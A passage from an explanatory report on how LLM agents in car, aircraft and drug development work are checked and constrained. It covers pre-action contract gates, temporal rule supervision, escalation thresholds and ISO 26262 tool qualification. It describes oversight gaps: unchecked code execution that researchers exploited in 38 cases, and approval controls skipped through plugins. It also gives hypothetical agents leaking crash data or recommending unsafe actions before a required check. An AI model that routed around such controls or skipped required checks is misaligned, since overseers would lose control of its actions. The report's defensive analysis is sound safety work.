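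## How the obstacles combine, and what restricting the agent achieves

Each obstacle to checking an agent has at least a partial remedy, but these are harder to apply when obstacles occur together, because the remedy for one often depends on something that another removes.

### One wrong rating

Suppose the brake agent rates a late build-up of brake pressure at motorway speed as S1, and the rating passes both the format script and a hurried engineer's review. Three months later, a colleague who knows that such collisions kill people asks why the agent chose S1.

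She reruns the agent on the same request, and this time it rates the hazard S3. The log shows that the scaffold compacted the history at step 28 and the summary dropped a requirement to rate severity at the highest speed the situation allows. The agent opened a document at step 31 and wrote the row at step 32. The log omits the document's text because the document contained a carmaker's crash data. The supplier deleted the document when the project ended, as the contract required. The provider has also replaced the model since then.

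The agent may have chosen S1 at random. It may have lacked the requirement and assumed a low speed. The confidential document may have described a minor collision. Or the old model may have been worse at such judgements than the new one.

To separate these explanations, the engineer could run all eight combinations of old or new model, requirement present or missing, and document present or missing. If one of these factors raised the share of S1 ratings from 20% to 60%, about 20 runs of each combination would probably be enough to detect it. All 160 runs would cost less than $300 at the price Miao and colleagues paid per analysis. But the old model is no longer available, which rules out four combinations, and the document is also gone, which rules out two more. The engineer could use the remaining two to test whether the requirement affects the new model, but that wouldn't establish why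 the old model gave the S1 rating.

She could have dealt with any one of these obstacles on its own. If the model change had been the only obstacle, she could have read in the log what the agent saw. If the incomplete log had been the only obstacle, she could have repeated the run with the same model and document.

She can still correct the row, but she can't tell which other rows to distrust. If the lost requirement caused the error, every row written after step 28 is suspect. If the document caused it, only the rows that relied on that document are suspect. If it was chance, any row could be wrong, and she has to check the whole table.

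### Remedies that conflict

The supplier could prepare better for the next investigation, but most of the measures have a cost elsewhere.

| Measure | What the engineer would gain | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Log the full text of every document | She could read what the agent read at step 31 | The log contains crash data that the supplier must protect and may have to delete |
| Keep the old model running | She could repeat the original run | Known errors stay in use for longer |
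| Use a local model | The supplier would control documents and updates | The model is usually weaker, so more ratings may be wrong |
| Pin every requirement | The rule about speed would survive compaction | Less room remains for reports, so compaction happens sooner |
| Run each project ten times | She could see which ratings vary | Somebody has to settle every disagreement |

Spending money can ease the conflict over reruns. If ten runs disagree on five of the forty rows, an engineer can start with those five. The other rows may still be wrong even though the runs agree on them, so expert review remains the main cost. The conflict over logs is harder to resolve, because the supplier can't buy the right to keep a document that its customer wants deleted.

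### Verifying a narrower claim

Many companies respond by restricting what the agent can do and showing that it stays within those limits, rather than trying to show that its work is correct.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues reviewed 92 studies and found that industrial projects handled invented content, varying output and excess information in much the same way, by limiting agents to actions whose results could be checked. Of the 13 industrial studies, five concerned testing, two concerned deployment and operations, and four covered several phases of development. This fits the review's wider finding that agents spread first where a test or similar run can check the output.

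None of the 13 studies was mainly about writing code, although code can also be run and tested. The researchers attribute this to large old codebases with undocumented constraints. They also excluded company reports and other work without peer review, where industrial practice is often reported first. The pattern is plausible, but 13 studies can't establish it.

One of the industrial systems helps a carmaker decide whether to release new software. One agent plans how to reach the decision, and a second may only carry out actions from a fixed list. This is a bounded workflow, in which ordinary code limits the steps and the model makes choices within them. The brake supplier could have code go through a list of driving situations, retrieve reports for each one, ask the model to draft the rows, and then calculate the integrity levels itself. The agent could then no longer skip a situation on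 the list, but it could still misjudge a severity rating.

### Checks before an action takes effect

The strength of a limit on an agent depends on what enforces it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of enforcement. A prompt-only limit is a request to the model, such as "do not email anyone outside the company". A code-checked limit is a test in the software, such as one that rejects outside addresses. A capability-bound limit means the agent lacks the tool for the action, such as an email tool.

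Code-checked limits often take the form of a contract, which software engineers write as

{*P*} *C* {*Q*}.

If the precondition *P* holds before the command *C* runs, the postcondition *Q* must hold afterwards. An engineer may be able to prove *Q* from the code of an ordinary program, but Weng and colleagues point out that when the command is a call to a language model, *Q* holds only if the surrounding program checks it.

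*ToolGate* (2026) applies contracts to an agent's tools:

1. The model describes the tool it needs, and the software finds candidates.
2. The software skips any tool whose precondition does not hold.
3. The model supplies the inputs, and the software runs the tool.
4. The software checks the result against the postcondition and records it only if it passes. Otherwise it tries another candidate, and it stops the run if none works.

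The last step keeps a bad result out of the agent's later work, but the tool has already acted by then. If the tool sent an email, rejecting the result won't unsend it. For irreversible actions, the important condition has to be the precondition, because it is checked before the tool acts.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) defines such a gate exactly. Let *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) be true if a tool with input *i* can change the system from state *s* to state *s*′. The gated tool has

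*D*\*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) = *Pre*(*i*, *s*) ∧ *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′),

so it can't do anything the original tool couldn't, and it does nothing unless the condition *Pre* holds. In one example, a tool that settles a contract takes no inputs from the agent and works only once the contract's goal has been met. Where nobody can state a condition formally, an "expert", which may be another language model, can judge it. The gate then guarantees that the expert approved, but not that the expert was right.

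Some rules concern the order of actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the example of a policy that requires approval before a refund and caps the amount. Its system, ContrAgent, translates such rules into small programs that check each proposed tool call and block it if it would break a rule in a way no later action could fix. On four benchmarks, ContrAgent was competitive with model judges and other safeguards, and its checks during a run were orders of magnitude faster.

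Blocking works less well for duties. The rule "after every refund, tell the customer" has the form

**G**(refund → **F** message),

where **G** means "always" and **F** means "eventually". Until the session ends, the agent could still send the message, so there is nothing to block. A company can get around this by blocking the final step. For example, the brake supplier's software could refuse to accept a hazard table until an engineer has seen every row rated S3.

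These gates remain reliable despite non-determinism and model updates because they don't depend on how the model behaves. They also take little effort to test. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) from BMW and Amazon Web Services replace the model with a stand-in that returns prepared replies, then compare the trace with what should have happened. The supplier could have the stand-in request a forbidden email and check that the software blocks it. The result is the same every time, so this test doesn't need hundreds of runs. It tests the software around the model and doesn't measure how often the real model would try to send such an email.

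### Reversible actions and escalation rules

Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that contracts should state which actions can be undone, and that agents should need stronger reasons for those that can't. In the simplest case, the brake agent has read-only access to the archive and can write only to a draft folder, so it can't damage the original reports. It could still leak them if it can also send messages or search the web, since a search query can contain crash data. Actions also become harder to undo over time. Anyone can correct a draft rating today, but after engineers have designed a brake around it, the correction is expensive.

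An escalation rule determines when the agent must stop and ask a person. If asking costs *c*, a missed error costs *L* and the chance of an error is *p*, asking is worthwhile when

*pL* > *c*,

assuming the person would catch the error. With a $50 review and a $10,000 error, the threshold is a chance of 0.5%. The supplier rarely knows *p* for a single row, and Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' own confidence was a poor guide to which results were wrong.

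Rules based on visible facts are more dependable. The supplier could send an engineer every row that combines motorway speed with a rating below S2. This would have caught the wrong S1 without needing the correct rating to compare against. But somebody has to think of the combination beforehand, and no such rule can flag a hazard that is missing from the table.

### Specifying part of a run

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending such rules to whole trajectories. Engineers seldom know in advance which steps an agent should take, but they often know what it must do, what it must never do and when it must ask for help. A partial specification states these requirements and leaves the rest open. The proposal is a research agenda, and the evidence behind it is limited in some areas. Of the 262 papers it reviewed, 105 were mainly about agents' behaviour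 and only 14 were mainly about whether a system stays valid over time.

The industrial example concerns agents that help set up an electric drive with an intermittent fault. A tool returns machine settings saved before a firmware update. One requirement is that the agent check the version of these data before it recommends any change to the settings. The agent may do everything else in any order, so different runs can all be acceptable. In one replayed run, however, the agent makes its recommendation before the check. It advises raising the current limit and restarting the drive, which is unsafe after the update.

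By that point, 2 of the agent's last 25 recommendations have been unsafe, a rate of 0.08 against a limit of 0.02. Mirto and colleagues invented this episode and its limits as an illustration, so the 0.08 is not a measured failure rate. In their scheme, the software blocks the unsafe recommendation immediately, whatever the rate, and the high rate triggers a review of the agent.

The example also shows that a short window is weak evidence of an agent's long-run error rate. One unsafe recommendation in 25 is a rate of 0.04, so a window of 25 meets the limit of 0.02 only if it contains none. If errors were independent, an agent with a long-run rate of exactly 0.02 would still exceed the limit in about 40% of such windows, since 1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40. Mirto and colleagues estimate that 2 errors in 25 are consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.25. Their range also assumes independence,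 but steps in one session are usually not independent.

### How complete the checks are in practice

An agent system can have checks and still lack the ones it needs. Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. One AI agent described what each call had to achieve, and a second used this description to work out the necessary checks without seeing the code. Other agents listed the checks in the code and compared them with the necessary ones. People reviewed the results of every step.

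The software checked something both before and after the call in 82% of the places, but 63% of the necessary checks were missing or too weak. Only 5.3% of the places met their whole contract. This measure is strict, because each place needed more than five checks on average and a single gap counts as failure. It also depends on the AI agents' view of which checks were necessary. But some gaps were clearly dangerous. Codewhale, for example, ran any reply that contained a certain kind of code block, without checking that anyone had approved running it. The researchers tried to exploit 60 such weaknesses and succeeded with 38, and a small code fix stopped all 38.

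*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) found a similar unevenness in 157 open-source agent projects. Of these, 87.3% had conventional software tests and 60.5% had security or safety tests. Only eight (5.1%) tested the agent against deliberate attempts to mislead it, such as instructions hidden in a web page.

Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on a computer, 137 had some form of approval control and 103 could isolate commands from the rest of the machine. But a project may give its agent several ways to do the same thing. If commands the agent runs directly need approval but those it runs through a plugin don't, the agent can do the same damage through the plugin. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend attaching each control to whatever needs protection, such as a file or password, and applying it however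 the agent tries to gain access.

They counted what the projects' public files contained, not how well it worked. Companies' private systems may be better or worse protected.

### VITAL, a framework for drug development

A company also has to decide how much checking each use deserves. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for agents in drug development. The paper comes mainly from AstraZeneca, the research services company IQVIA and the chip maker NVIDIA. The method has four layers: define the use and its risk, put basic controls in place, test the agent's behaviour along the whole trajectory, and document the evidence.

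The risk score is

*R* = *A* × *M*(reversibility) × *M*(transparency) × *M*(patient impact).

*A* runs from 1, for an agent that only retrieves text, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The multipliers for reversibility and transparency range from 1 to 1.5, and the multiplier for direct effects on patients ranges from 1 to 3. Agents with higher scores need more tests, documentation and monitoring.

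| Use | *A* | Reversibility | Transparency | Patient impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing trial sites | 5.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 6.9 (moderate) |
| Analysing disease and treatment data | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 10.0 (high) |
| Forecasting and rescuing enrolment | 6 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 11.7 (high) |
| Weighing up trial designs | 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 30.4 (very high) |

The value of *A* should reflect what the agent could do if its controls failed, not just what it is supposed to do. Telling the agent not to send emails therefore wouldn't lower the score, but removing its email tool might. The framework also covers whether human reviewers can intervene in practice. A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation can't tell that the agent missed a source early on, and one who only gives approval at the beginning has little control over what follows.

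Burugupalli and colleagues based the framework on 113 publications and other documents, a comparison of existing regulations and interviews with 18 experts. Two of the four uses are real AstraZeneca systems, but the other two and the multipliers are illustrative. With milder multipliers, three of the four uses dropped to a lower category, so the reliability of the categories depends on the multipliers a company chooses.

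Nobody has yet shown that the framework catches more failures than existing practice. The researchers plan to test it on three to five systems over 12 to 18 months and measure whether independent assessors assign the same risk category. They withheld details of the two real systems as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't repeat the assessments.

### What tool qualification asks for

In the car and aircraft industries, a company may have to qualify an agent as a tool before relying on it. Under ISO 26262, the company assesses whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or let one pass, and how likely later steps are to prevent or detect that error. These two assessments determine a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. A tool at level 1 needs no qualification. At levels 2 and 3, the company needs evidence such as tests against the tool's requirements,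 a review of how its developer built it, or experience from earlier use.

The aviation standard DO-330 takes a similar approach. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), it requires formal qualification of tools that replace or automate verification tasks, and qualifying a tool can take as much time as the tool saves. A company can reuse a qualified tool without repeating the process, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), only if the version, requirements, supporting documents, operating environment and required level of qualification are all unchanged. If the tool changes, an analysis determines which evidence to renew, and the applicant has to prove that the rest still applies.

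| Demand | Can the brake agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| A defined use | Yes, if the supplier keeps it narrow |
| A fixed version and environment | Yes with a frozen local model, but hardly with a hosted model that changes without notice |
| Tests against requirements | Yes for formats, permitted sources and blocked actions, but only through expert judgement for severity |
| Known malfunctions | Partly, because engineers can list types of error but not every input that causes them |
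| Traceable results | Partly, because a log can link a rating to its sources but may not show the real reason for it |

The demand for traceability affects other kinds of machine learning too. Abboush (2026), in *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models*, notes that the opaque decisions of conventional classifiers fit poorly with the traceability that ISO 26262 requires.

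The easiest way to satisfy the car standard is to catch the agent's errors with later checks, before they do harm. If an agent converts files and a script compares every field with the original, the supplier has a good case for level 1. The supplier then has to justify its trust in the script, which is much simpler than the agent. Severity ratings probably have no check that reliable, except having an engineer redo every row.

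### Whether limits defeat the purpose

Agents are useful because they can work out how to reach a goal without being given the steps. If a company has to specify every step in advance, it might as well write an ordinary program. Foster makes the same distinction between a process, which executes a program, and an agent, which pursues a goal.

This is a serious objection to rigid workflows, but a weaker one to rules that only forbid certain actions. The drive-repair agent could investigate the fault in any order as long as it checked the data version before recommending a change. Foster also argues that proving an agent will never choose a harmful action may be impossible, because nobody can list all the plans it might make. A company can instead enforce the most important rules in a small, trusted mechanism outside the agent. The company then has to verify only that mechanism, and the agent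 can still plan freely within the rules.

A guarantee of this kind can be worth a lot even if the agent's work is no more accurate. Suppose the brake agent spoils one table in twenty, which costs $500 to redo, and once in a thousand runs emails crash data to an outsider, which costs $1 million. The expected loss per run is $25 from bad tables and $1,000 from leaks. Taking away the email tool, and any other way to send data out, removes the larger loss even though the agent spoils as many tables as before. The supplier also no longer needs the roughly 3,000 clean runs it would take to rule out such rare leaks by testing.

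*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) suggests giving an agent more power only as evidence grows that the company can limit the agent's authority, detect its failures and recover from them. The paper calls this "justified delegation" and presents it as a rule of thumb, not a tested method. By this rule, a narrow coding agent with good tests may deserve more freedom than a more capable general agent that nobody can check.

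The objection is strongest when the company wants the agent's judgement rather than its actions. A brake agent with read-only access and no way to send anything can't leak a report or alter a record, but it can still wrongly rate a fatal collision as S1.
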